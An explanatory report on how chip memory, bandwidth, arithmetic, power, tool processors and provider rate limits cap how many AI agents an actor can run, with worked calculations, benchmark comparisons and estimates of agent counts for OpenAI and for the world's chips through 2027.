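# How hardware requirements limit how many AI agents an actor can run

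## What running an AI agent requires

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop: it plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts on the results over many steps. Every step takes time on computer hardware, mainly on specialised chips, which are expensive and in short supply. An actor (a laboratory, company, state, criminal group or individual) can therefore run only a limited number of agents at once. For example, the number that a company with a copy of a capable model and a hundred chips can run depends on which model it is, how long the agents' tasks are, how slow an agent can become before it stops being useful, and what counts as one agent.

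### From an instruction to an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer who works on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, describes how the agent carries out an instruction. When a user types an instruction, a program on the user's machine combines it with some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the folder in which the agent is working, then sends all of this to a server that holds the model. Software on the server splits the text into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The model computes one new token at a time until it has produced either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the earlier text and sends everything back for another round.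 A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The text an agent has to work with at a given moment is its context, which grows with every round. Each model has a maximum context length, called the context window, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the conversation passes a set length. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four sets of research, web and coding tasks. Contexts reached up to 100,000 tokens and tasks took up to 100 model calls, but each round typically added only 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, so nearly all the text sent to the model is text it has already processed.

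Much of what an agent requires of a chip comes from running the model again for each token. To produce a token, the model needs intermediate results for all the preceding tokens. Serving software stores these results in the key-value cache so the chip doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache takes up chip memory and grows with the context. Each agent needs its own cache, except for the part covering any opening text it shares with other agents.

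The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and one copy of them can serve many agents. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model Jaiswal and colleagues used in their tests, has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, meaning they are used to produce a given token. These active parameters account for most of the arithmetic, but memory has to hold all 30 billion because the next token may need different ones.

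A chip must move a model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic units before it can compute with them. Once it has moved them for one agent, it can use them for others in little extra time. Serving many agents together like this is called batching, and it helps an actor who wants many agents because they work on separate tasks and can share each reading of the weights. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, object that batching does nothing for an individual agent, which must wait for each token in turn because its steps depend on one another, and that large batches lengthen the wait. Their objection concerns how soon one agent finishes, so an actor running many agents still benefits from batching.

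Analysts usually measure chips against Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory) of 3.35 terabytes a second, and a power draw of 700 watts. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, normally by arithmetic speed alone, which is a rough measure for agents. *AI chips*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, reports a newer index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

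### Three ways of counting agents

Published figures often mix three different quantities under the word "agents".

Registered agents are agents that someone has named, described and made available in a directory. Under A2A, a standard through which one agent can hand work to another, an agent's operator publishes an Agent Card that sets out what the agent can do (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*). A listed agent occupies no chip until someone calls on it, so the number of listings can grow very large without any new hardware. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers published these tools for agents to use, so the count doesn't show how many agents are running.

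Concurrent agents are those in progress at the same moment, including any that are waiting for a tool to return. This is the count that hardware limits most directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and hardware, measures it by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents on a computer system to find the largest number the system can sustain. The test sets a minimum output speed for each agent and a maximum delay before its first token. These targets are needed because almost any system can take on another agent if all of them are allowed to slow down.

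A human-equivalent worker is the amount of agent activity that does one person's work, on tasks that agents can do. Epoch AI estimates how many of these workers a company's models amount to by dividing the tokens the models produce in a day by the token equivalent of one person's working day. It calculates that equivalent in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, typically 100,000 to 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. The choice between these methods can change the estimate more than thirtyfold.

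Different ways of counting agents can give very different numbers for the same hardware. A hypothetical firm with one server has 500 agents registered in its company directory, including one for supplier invoices and another for travel claims. At eleven in the morning, 40 agents are concurrent, meaning they have a task in progress. The model is producing text for 12 of them, at about 23 tokens a second each, while the other 28 wait for a tool or for their turn. If the server keeps up this pace around the clock, it produces about 24 million tokens a day. That output is equivalent to 100 human workers by the thinking-speed yardstick, and between 3 and 30 by the software-task yardstick. The figure of 100 can exceed the 40 concurrent agents because the server runs through the night and produces text faster than a person is assumed to think.

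None of the numbers in the example is a mistake, and a press release could give any of them. Published totals can vary in the same way. They go as high as nearly 2 billion agents on cheap models, the upper bound that Stewart (2026) gives in *The Epoch Brief*.

### The scarcest resource sets the limit

For any one resource, the relation is a division:

**number of agents = usable capacity ÷ capacity used per agent**

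Each agent needs several resources at once. Dividing an actor's supply of each resource by the amount one agent uses shows how many agents that resource can support, and the smallest result is the limit. If a server has enough memory for 40 agents, bandwidth for 60 and electricity for 200, it can run 40, and a larger power supply would not increase that number.

Measurements by Jaiswal and colleagues on a single H100 illustrate this relation. After the weights and other overheads, about 32 gibibytes (GiB, a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) of chip memory remained usable for key-value caches. With 20 agents in progress, the caches came to 127 GiB, a little over 6 GiB each, so the chip had room for about five. In practice, the chip processed between four and nine model requests at a time, however many agents were in progress.

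Twenty agents could be in progress at once because an agent doesn't need the chip while it waits for a tool, which can take 100 seconds or more. During that wait, the serving software can move the agent's cache to the server's ordinary memory or to disk and give the space to another agent. According to *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), keeping the cache on the chip during a tool call saves recomputation but fills memory while the agent is idle. Moving the cache also causes delays. In Jaiswal and colleagues' tests, fetching a 5 GiB cache from disk took 1 to 2.5 seconds under average load, and in the worst case an average of half the agents in progress were stalled until their caches came back. Twenty was the largest number of agents the experiment tried. The results show that the limit on concurrent agents can be well above the number that fit on the chip, and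 that waiting time rises as an actor approaches that limit.

Some operators would do better to stop short of that point. *CONCUR* (2026) presents a system that limits the number of agents based on the state of the cache, because too many agents competing for cache space can reduce the total work done. This suggests that an actor who keeps adding agents to a full server may end up with less output.

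Which resource runs out first depends on the work as well as the machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). With requests of 8,000 tokens, memory bandwidth is the bottleneck up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic speed is the bottleneck beyond that. With requests of 25,000 tokens, which are closer to what agents send, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users. These figures come from a simplified model, before the paper corrects for inefficiencies in real systems, but it is clear enough that longer contexts make arithmetic speed the bottleneck at a lower number of users.

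Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs). According to *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), the program that assembles prompts and interprets the model's replies runs mainly on these processors and sends its model calls to a separate serving system. Tools such as code tests or database searches need their own machines. If agents spend most of their time compiling software, a shortage of ordinary processors could limit how many an actor can run, even when it has idle AI chips.

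The electricity supply limits how many agents a site can run. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so one megawatt can power at most about a thousand chips, and fewer if it also has to power the cooling. Artificial Analysis therefore gives the main result of its test in agents per megawatt. The trade outlet Forkast reported a result of 91,507 for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with each agent producing at least 20 tokens a second, and said this was roughly twenty times the result for the older H200. An actor that cannot get more power can still run more agents by replacing its chips with newer ones.

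Hardware costs money, and actors spend vastly different amounts on it. The H100 chip sold for $34,000 at its release. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even a buyer on that scale depends on what manufacturers can deliver. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) derives the future number of AI chips from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each chip, because its supply limits chip production.

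### How actors get their capacity

An actor that owns chips decides what they run and directly faces the limits of memory, bandwidth, arithmetic and power. But the number of chips an actor owns can be far from the number it could use to run agents, because laboratories also use capacity that belongs to others. For example, Ali and colleagues cite a 750-megawatt agreement under which the chip company Cerebras supplies OpenAI with inference. Epoch AI estimates the owners and users of AI chips separately, and introduced its estimates for users in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates.

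An actor can also rent chips and pay by the hour. SemiAnalysis puts the price of an H100 from specialised cloud companies at about $1.55 an hour, or about $37 a day. Renters face the same technical limits as owners, but they can add more chips for just a week if the cloud company has any available. Both renters and owners need to have the model's weights, which for anyone other than its developer usually means using an open-weight model.

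Most users of agents have neither chips nor model weights, so they buy tokens from a provider. With Codex, for example, the loop runs on the user's machine while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. Budgets and rate limits (a provider's ceiling on a customer's requests or tokens per minute) restrict these users long before the number of chips does. If a provider allows 2 million tokens a minute and each agent uses 40,000, the customer can run 50 agents, whatever the size of the provider's data centres. Epoch AI cites reports that some software engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. It estimates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, so the same budget can run five times as many agents on the cheaper model. The same $300 would rent eight H100s for a day. Expense is already a problem for small actors. In February,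 Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) described running swarms of agents as "expensive and exhausting". It was exhausting for the developers because they had to supervise the agents.

An actor can also run a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer, without paying a provider or facing a rate limit. Memory then runs short quickly. *AgentServe* (2026) tested several agents together on single graphics cards, one of them with 24 gigabytes of memory. Doubling each agent's context to 8,192 tokens would have raised its cache to 1 GiB and the total load above the card's memory, unless the contexts were shortened again or quantization was used to store the numbers with fewer bits. The agents in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests had contexts up to twelve times as long.

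## Calculating the limit from chip specifications

A server's data sheet lists its memory, its memory bandwidth and the number of operations it can perform per second. The published design of an open-weight model gives the size of its weights and of the cache it needs for each agent. These figures are enough to estimate how many agents the server can run. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the software uses the hardware's full capacity.

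### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory needed to store a model's weights is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, which is 1 at 8-bit precision and 0.5 at 4-bit. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The 4-bit version that Moonshot released takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*.

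AI servers commonly contain eight chips. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 GB of memory each, have 1,128 GB in total. That is too little to hold Kimi K3's weights, so an actor with one such server can't run even one Kimi K3 agent at normal speed. Eight of the newer B300 chips, with 288 GB each, have 2,304 GB, which is enough to hold the weights and leave about 744 GB for everything else.

An actor can get around this condition by keeping some of the weights in slower memory, but the model then runs very slowly. The hobbyist whose machine Tom's Hardware describes shrank Kimi K3 to 865 GB and kept most of it in ordinary memory and Optane, a slower kind of memory. The model produced 3.11 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take more than two and a half minutes. An agent may need hundreds of replies to finish a task.

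### The cache that each agent adds

A language model consists of layers, and in each layer it compares the current token with the earlier ones, a step called attention. For every earlier token it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the key-value cache stores. The attention step runs several times in parallel, in units called heads. In the standard design, the size of one agent's cache is:

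**cache per agent = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × context length**

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Ali and colleagues apply the formula to Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At one byte per number, the keys and values take about 160 kilobytes (KB) per token, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 20 GB. The model's weights take 70 GB at 8 bits each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves at most 10 GB, enough for one agent with a context of about 60,000 tokens.

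Many newer models compress the cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. For each token, it stores one list of 576 numbers per layer and reconstructs the keys and values of all its heads from that list. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 KB a token. If the model kept a separate key and value for each of its 128 heads, it would need about 4 MB a token, and one agent with a 100,000-token context would fill 400 GB.

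Other recent models, including Kimi K3, keep a cache for some layers and a "recurrent state" for others. The recurrent state is a summary of the text so far that stays the same size as the text grows. *Reducing Batch Makespan for LLM Agent Workloads through Inference-Environment Coordination* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calculation to these hybrid models. The number of agents whose stored results fit on one copy of the model is the memory available for those results divided by the combined size of one agent's cache and recurrent state.

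The serving software that Feng and colleagues use stores the two kinds of data in separate areas of memory, whose sizes the operator fixes in advance. A poor split wastes space. Suppose 100 GB is available and each agent needs 3 GB of cache and 1 GB of recurrent state. With 75 GB for cache and 25 GB for recurrent state, the memory holds 25 agents. With 50 GB for each, it holds only 16, because the cache area has no room for another, and about two thirds of the recurrent state area is unused.

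### A worked example on eight chips

DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, but its design is well documented and simple enough to follow through every step. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The memory calculation is:

**agents in memory = (total memory − weights − overhead) ÷ cache per agent**

Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory. The weights take 671 GB at 8 bits per weight, which leaves 457 GB. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 GB of cache, so at most 65 agents fit. This excludes overhead, such as the working space the chips need during a calculation. If overhead takes a tenth of the total memory, the number falls to 48.

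The result depends heavily on the length of the contexts, which grow while the agents work. NVIDIA (2026) shows by how much in its account of MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark that includes recorded coding sessions and business workflows. The median context was about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response and about 200,000 by the 300th, though few sessions lasted that long. For the server in the example, with no allowance for overhead, the effect would be:

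| Context per agent | Cache per agent | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 2.1 GB | 216 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 65 |
| 200,000 tokens | 14.1 GB | 32 |
| 262,000 tokens | 18.4 GB | 24 |

DeepSeek-V3's context window ends at 128,000 tokens, so the last two rows apply to a model with the same dimensions and a longer window.

An operator who starts 216 agents at once will run out of memory as their contexts grow. If the agents start at different times, their contexts will differ in length, and the average length determines how many fit. Feng and colleagues more cautiously plan for the average length at the end of a task. They treat the result as a guide to how many agents to admit, because a server can sometimes handle more if each agent returns before the software deletes its cache.

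### How bandwidth limits speed

To produce each token, the chips have to read the weights and the agent's whole cache from memory, which takes at least the amount of data divided by the memory bandwidth. Ali and colleagues use this to calculate that an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read a 70 GB model, so an agent running alone on that chip gets at most 48 tokens a second.

Batching lets agents share each reading of the weights, but the server has to read each agent's cache separately. Each H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight of them has 38.4 terabytes a second. With 65 agents in memory, the server reads up to 1,128 GB to generate one more token for each agent. That takes about 29 milliseconds, so each agent generates about 34 tokens a second and the whole server about 2,200.

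This calculation assumes that the server reads all the weights every time, although DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of them for each token. Most of its weights are divided into groups called experts. A typical layer has 256 of these, and each token uses eight of them plus one more that every token uses. A single agent therefore needs only a small part of the weights for each token. But 65 agents use different experts, and if the experts were chosen at random, the agents would together use about 87 per cent of them. An actor with a full server therefore saves little by not reading inactive weights.

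A minimum speed can lower the number of agents well below what memory allows. At 50 tokens a second, the server has 20 milliseconds for each token and can read 768 GB in that time. Allowing for the experts that go unused, it can serve about 40 agents with 100,000-token contexts, compared with the 65 that fit. (Some software gets around this limit in part by drafting several tokens and checking them in a single reading of the weights.)

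Longer contexts also reduce the server's total output. With 262,000 tokens each, the 24 agents that fit would each run somewhat faster than the 65 did, because together they activate fewer experts, but the server would produce about half as much text.

Chips differ in how long they take to read their whole memory. According to the specifications that Ali and colleagues list, an H200 takes 29 milliseconds and a B300 takes 36. Nvidia's Rubin chip has as much memory as the B300 but a bandwidth of at least 20 terabytes a second, so it takes about 14 milliseconds. An actor with Rubin chips could fill the memory with caches and still generate more than 50 tokens a second for every agent.

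Some specialised chips go much further in the same direction. The Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia sells as a companion to its ordinary AI chips, reads its memory at about 150 terabytes a second but holds only half a gigabyte. A rack of 256 holds 128 GB, so an actor would need six racks just to hold the weights of DeepSeek-V3. These chips can run an individual agent very fast, but storing the caches of many agents requires the larger memory of ordinary chips.

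### How arithmetic limits the reading of new text

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, this is 74 billion operations per token. Ali and colleagues list the H200 at about one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which is roughly half of Nvidia's stated peak and therefore a reasonable allowance for real use. At that rate, eight chips can multiply 65 new tokens by the active weights in under a millisecond. Attention takes longer, but still less than the 29 milliseconds needed to read from memory. Memory bandwidth is therefore the tighter limit while the agents are writing.

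Long inputs reverse this, because the model can process all their tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it once. By the two-operations rule, an input of 100,000 tokens takes at least 7.4 quadrillion operations, or about 0.9 seconds on the server. The rule leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the context. At 100,000 tokens, attention in DeepSeek-V3 needs more than three times as much arithmetic as the rule counts, so processing the input takes closer to four seconds.

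The server seldom has to do all of that work, because most of an agent's text is already in the cache. The example server takes about 0.14 seconds to process 2,000 new tokens, a typical round in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests, against a cached context of 100,000 tokens. If the software has deleted the cache, the server needs the full four seconds. For 65 agents, each round then takes more than 4 minutes of arithmetic instead of about 9 seconds. *CONCUR* is designed to prevent the overcrowding that causes this extra arithmetic.

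Because reading new text requires a lot of arithmetic and writing requires a lot of memory bandwidth, some operators assign the two jobs to different chips. Earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues found that this let a system handle two to seven times as many requests within fixed time limits. However, the caches then have to be sent between the two groups of chips, so the network connecting them becomes another possible limit.

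### Waiting, shared text and failed steps

The calculation so far treats every agent as if it were writing all the time. Ali and colleagues calculate the length of a task more fully by adding up the time taken by each of its rounds. A round's time is the sum of the delay before the first token, the time spent writing, the time the tool takes, any time in a queue and a small overhead for preparing the request.

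Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens a round, which takes 15 seconds at 34 tokens a second, and then waits 15 seconds for a tool. A task of 40 rounds takes 20 minutes. If every agent keeps its cache on the chips throughout, the server can have 65 agents in progress and complete 195 tasks an hour. Chips that generated tokens twice as fast would shorten each round by only a quarter, because the tool would still take 15 seconds.

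The operator can instead move the caches of waiting agents to ordinary memory, which is cheaper. Agents in this example wait half the time, so the server could in principle have 130 in progress, with 65 on the chips and 65 waiting. The waiting agents' caches would take up about 457 GB of ordinary memory.

The server would probably run short of arithmetic capacity before it reached 130 agents. If each of the 130 agents adds 2,000 tokens every 30 seconds, processing that new text takes about 19 of every 30 seconds, and the chips must also generate text for the agents that are writing. Moving caches off the chips relieves only the memory limit.

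Sharing cached text between agents raises the number that fit in memory, without this drawback. Agents from the same operator often begin with the same instructions, tool descriptions and business rules, and the server can store the cache for that opening once. If the first 20,000 of each agent's 100,000 tokens are identical, the shared part takes 1.4 GB in total and each agent's own part takes 5.6 GB, so the number of agents that fit rises from 65 to 81. An actor who gives every agent the same long briefing gains more from this than one whose agents work for different customers.

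Failed steps have the opposite effect, because agents use capacity to repeat work. Ali and colleagues calculate that if an agent has to start again whenever a step fails, a failure rate of 1 per cent per step makes it do 65 per cent more work on a 50-step task than it would without failures. At 2 per cent and 100 steps, it does about seven times as much. Saving the agent's progress after every step removes nearly all of this extra work, since the agent then repeats only the failed step. These figures come from a formula that assumes failures are independent, and the paper reports no measurements. They show that two actors with the same number of concurrent agents can complete very different numbers of tasks.

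### Processors for the agents' tools

Agents that run code or use a browser do so in environments that need ordinary processors or outside services with their own quotas. An AI chip's specifications don't cover these requirements. If agents spend half their time using tools and the actor's processors can run 40 environments at once, the actor can keep at most about 80 agents busy, however many AI chips it has.

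Many systems control the use of both chips and tools with a single limit on the number of agents in progress. When the tools can handle fewer agents than the chips can, a high limit overloads the tools and a low one leaves the chips idle while agents wait for results. Feng and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group replaced this single limit with two, one on the number of tasks in progress and one on the number of tool environments running at the same time. Agents that have finished writing can then queue for a tool while others use the chips.

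Queues also cause a problem when an operator needs a whole batch of tasks to finish. If a long task repeatedly waits behind short ones, it may still be running when almost everything else is done, leaving most of the hardware idle. Feng and colleagues' system prioritizes tasks in the tool queue that seem likely to be long, based on their progress so far. It also tries to send each agent back to the server that holds its cache, unless that server is too busy.

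The team tested the system with two of Ant Group's own models on four sets of agent tasks, covering programming, web research and software tool use. Batches took between 10.4 and 65.0 per cent less time to complete, and the models' scores stayed about the same. The same hardware could therefore complete about 12 per cent more batches in a day at the low end of that range, and nearly three times as many at the high end. The separate limits account for only part of this gain, because the system also used a new queueing order, better routing and a better division of memory. The wide range also suggests that the benefit depends strongly on the task.

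### Comparing the calculation with measurements

*Blackwell Dominates*, a test of several Nvidia chips by the cloud company CloudRift, shows how longer contexts reduce output. The test ran GLM-4.6, an older open-weight model, on servers with eight chips. When the context grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the total output of eight H200s fell by 46.5 per cent and that of eight H100s by 63.7 per cent. This agrees with the calculation, because chips must read more data for every token when contexts are longer, and the H100 has less memory and bandwidth to spare. Agents typically use longer contexts than those tested, so their losses would be greater.

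Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*) is a more complete version of the calculation. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site ixbt.com. An agent deep into a long task sends requests of about this kind.

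According to the Russian report, one GB300 chip, which combines a B300 with an Nvidia processor, has eight times the capacity of an H200 by this index. No single specification explains a gap that large. The B300 has about twice the memory of the H200 and 1.7 times the bandwidth. A model's weights take up the same space on both, so the memory left for caches differs by a larger factor than total memory does. When eight chips run DeepSeek-V3, the B300s have 1,633 GB left and the H200s have 457 GB, a ratio of 3.6.

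Nvidia also sells the GB300 in racks of 72 closely linked chips, which can share one copy of the weights. Each chip in such a rack has room for nearly five times as many of these agents as an H200 in the eight-chip server. Faster arithmetic and support for 4-bit numbers could account for the rest.

On the index, the VR200, from Nvidia's Rubin generation, has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, a smaller gain than in the previous step. The two have the same amount of memory, so memory size can't explain the gain, which is close to the roughly 2.5-fold increase in bandwidth.

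Epoch AI also checked the index against a real system running Kimi K3 on GB300 chips. According to the Russian report, actual throughput was about half of what the index predicted. The index doesn't account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs, and either could explain the shortfall. Although it covers only one model and one type of chip, the check suggests that an actor who calculates a ceiling of 65 agents should plan for closer to 30 until a test on the actual server shows otherwise.

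Benchmarks that replay agents' work show much larger differences between chips than the index does. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the first results from Artificial Analysis' test, which Nvidia published for the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. A GB300 sustained 57.5 concurrent agents and an H200 sustained 1.4, a ratio of 41, compared with 8 in the index.

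The memory formula shows how such a ratio can arise. A model with 1,000 GB of weights would leave 128 GB free on eight H200s and 1,304 GB free on eight B300s, about ten times as much. A slightly larger model would not fit on the H200s at all. The advantage of a newer chip therefore depends on the model, and it is greatest for models that almost fill the older chip's memory. Nvidia also had good reason to tune its software for the newer product.

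The MLPerf Endpoints benchmark provides another comparison, using Kimi K3. NVIDIA reports that, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens a second on average, 32 Vera Rubin chips handled 1,024 queries at once and 48 GB300 chips handled 48. That is 32 queries per Vera Rubin chip and one per GB300 chip, a ratio of 32, compared with 2.2 in the index. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, has verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result is provisional.

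The minimum speed of 50 tokens a second explains part of the difference. Nvidia found that the newer system was three to five times as fast for each user, across three models, when both systems handled the same number of queries. A system that falls just below the minimum at a given load has to reduce its load until it is fast enough, so a moderate difference in speed can become a very large difference in the number of queries each system can handle.

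The same GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents in one test and a single query in another. The tests used different models and counted different things, since Artificial Analysis includes the time agents spend waiting for tools.

SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K3 on chips from different manufacturers using AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, the H200 system reached a concurrency of about one. The system with AMD's MI355X, which has as much memory and bandwidth as the B300, reached about ten, six or three, depending on the speed required. A million tokens cost $4.85 on the H200s and between $0.09 and $0.21 on the AMD chips. *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, also by SemiAnalysis, attributes the poor results of the H200's generation partly to the model's size, as expected from the memory calculation.

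Software can matter as much as the specifications. In the same tests, when requests took 40 to 60 seconds, the MI355X running AMD's own serving software produced more output per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack running vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Many customers don't use AMD's software, so SemiAnalysis urges AMD to add its improvements to vLLM.

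## Estimates of how many agents a company or the world could run

The newest estimate for the whole world comes from a report by Jason Li of Epoch AI, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* According to Stewart, the report estimates that those chips could run about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper open-weight model. Earlier estimates run from 100,000 to several hundred million agents, but some cover one company's chips and others the world's. They also differ in their assumptions about what one agent uses and in their definitions of an agent.

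### Chips shipped from 2025 to 2027

Li and Bye define an agent as one concurrent, continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code, Codex or Meta's Muse.

The estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the bottleneck in chip production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of that supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so very little of it goes into anything else. Li projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 and worked out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 they would allow. The rest is one multiplication:

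**agents = GB300-equivalents × concurrent agents per GB300**

In Artificial Analysis' test, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and the range of 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models would mean only one to five agents per chip. Nvidia rates the AI chip in a GB300 at up to 1,400 watts, so 33 million of them would draw up to about 46 gigawatts, not counting cooling. All the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Li and Bye accept that building data centres could delay the use of the new chips.

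The choice of model affects the estimate more than anything else. The estimate is 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of the five models in the report. Switching every chip to DeepSeek V4 Pro would multiply that number by more than thirty.

Short contexts may also have raised the cheap model's figure. According to NVIDIA, requests in Artificial Analysis' test average about 27,000 tokens, and a simulated tool call typically takes one second. Agents on long tasks can have contexts several times that length, which would lower the figure, while slower tools would raise it.

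The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents, although companies also need chips for training, experiments and ordinary chatbots. Li and Bye account for these other uses only when they check the estimate against revenue, by assuming that a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. If only a fifth of the computing power ran agents, there would be 6 to 34 million agents on the most capable models.

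At current prices, that fifth would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The top of the projected revenue range is about twice the bottom, as is true of the range for Claude Fable 5. If the revenue figures refer to that model, each agent in paid use would have to bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour, day and night. Unless prices fall a lot, the chips could run many more agents than customers would pay for.

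Li and Bye compare agents with employees by the hours they work. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so one agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The 30 to 170 million agents therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people, and the 1.9 billion agents work as many as 8 billion people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The conversion doesn't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour.

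### OpenAI's chips in 2025

A year earlier, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated OpenAI's number of human-equivalent workers from the number of tokens its models produce.

Inputs published by Epoch AI give an estimate of how many tokens OpenAI can produce a day. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips rarely reach their peak speed when they run a model, so the calculation assumes 5 to 30 per cent of that speed, which gives around 10²⁵ operations a day. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5. If it has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips can produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

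A separate calculation based on usage gives about 20 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and customers who connect their own software to the models add a quarter more. The combined estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day.

The agreement between the two calculations is reassuring, although the average message length and the number of active parameters are both guesses. Epoch AI also cites Google's models, which processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (the post gives 35 trillion). This is a weaker check because a count of tokens processed normally includes the text that models read, whereas the estimate for OpenAI covers only the text its models write.

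An estimate based on thinking speed equates one worker with 240,000 tokens per working day, so 19 trillion tokens a day equal about 80 million workers. An estimate based on software tasks equates one worker with 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combine the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, although the summary line of their post gives the figure as "tens of millions".

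Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. They would also be hundreds of times as numerous as the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI laboratories, a more relevant comparison if a laboratory used them for AI research. These comparisons apply only to tasks that the model can already do.

### How many tokens make a working day

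Other authors have chosen other yardsticks for a person's output. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, allowed 10 tokens a second for everything a person writes, says and thinks, which he regarded as generous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute. Applied to the same 19 trillion tokens a day, the yardsticks give these results:

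| Yardstick | Tokens in eight hours | Workers OpenAI could deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Writing, speech and thought (Davidson) | 288,000 | 66 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low use | 800,000 | 24 million |
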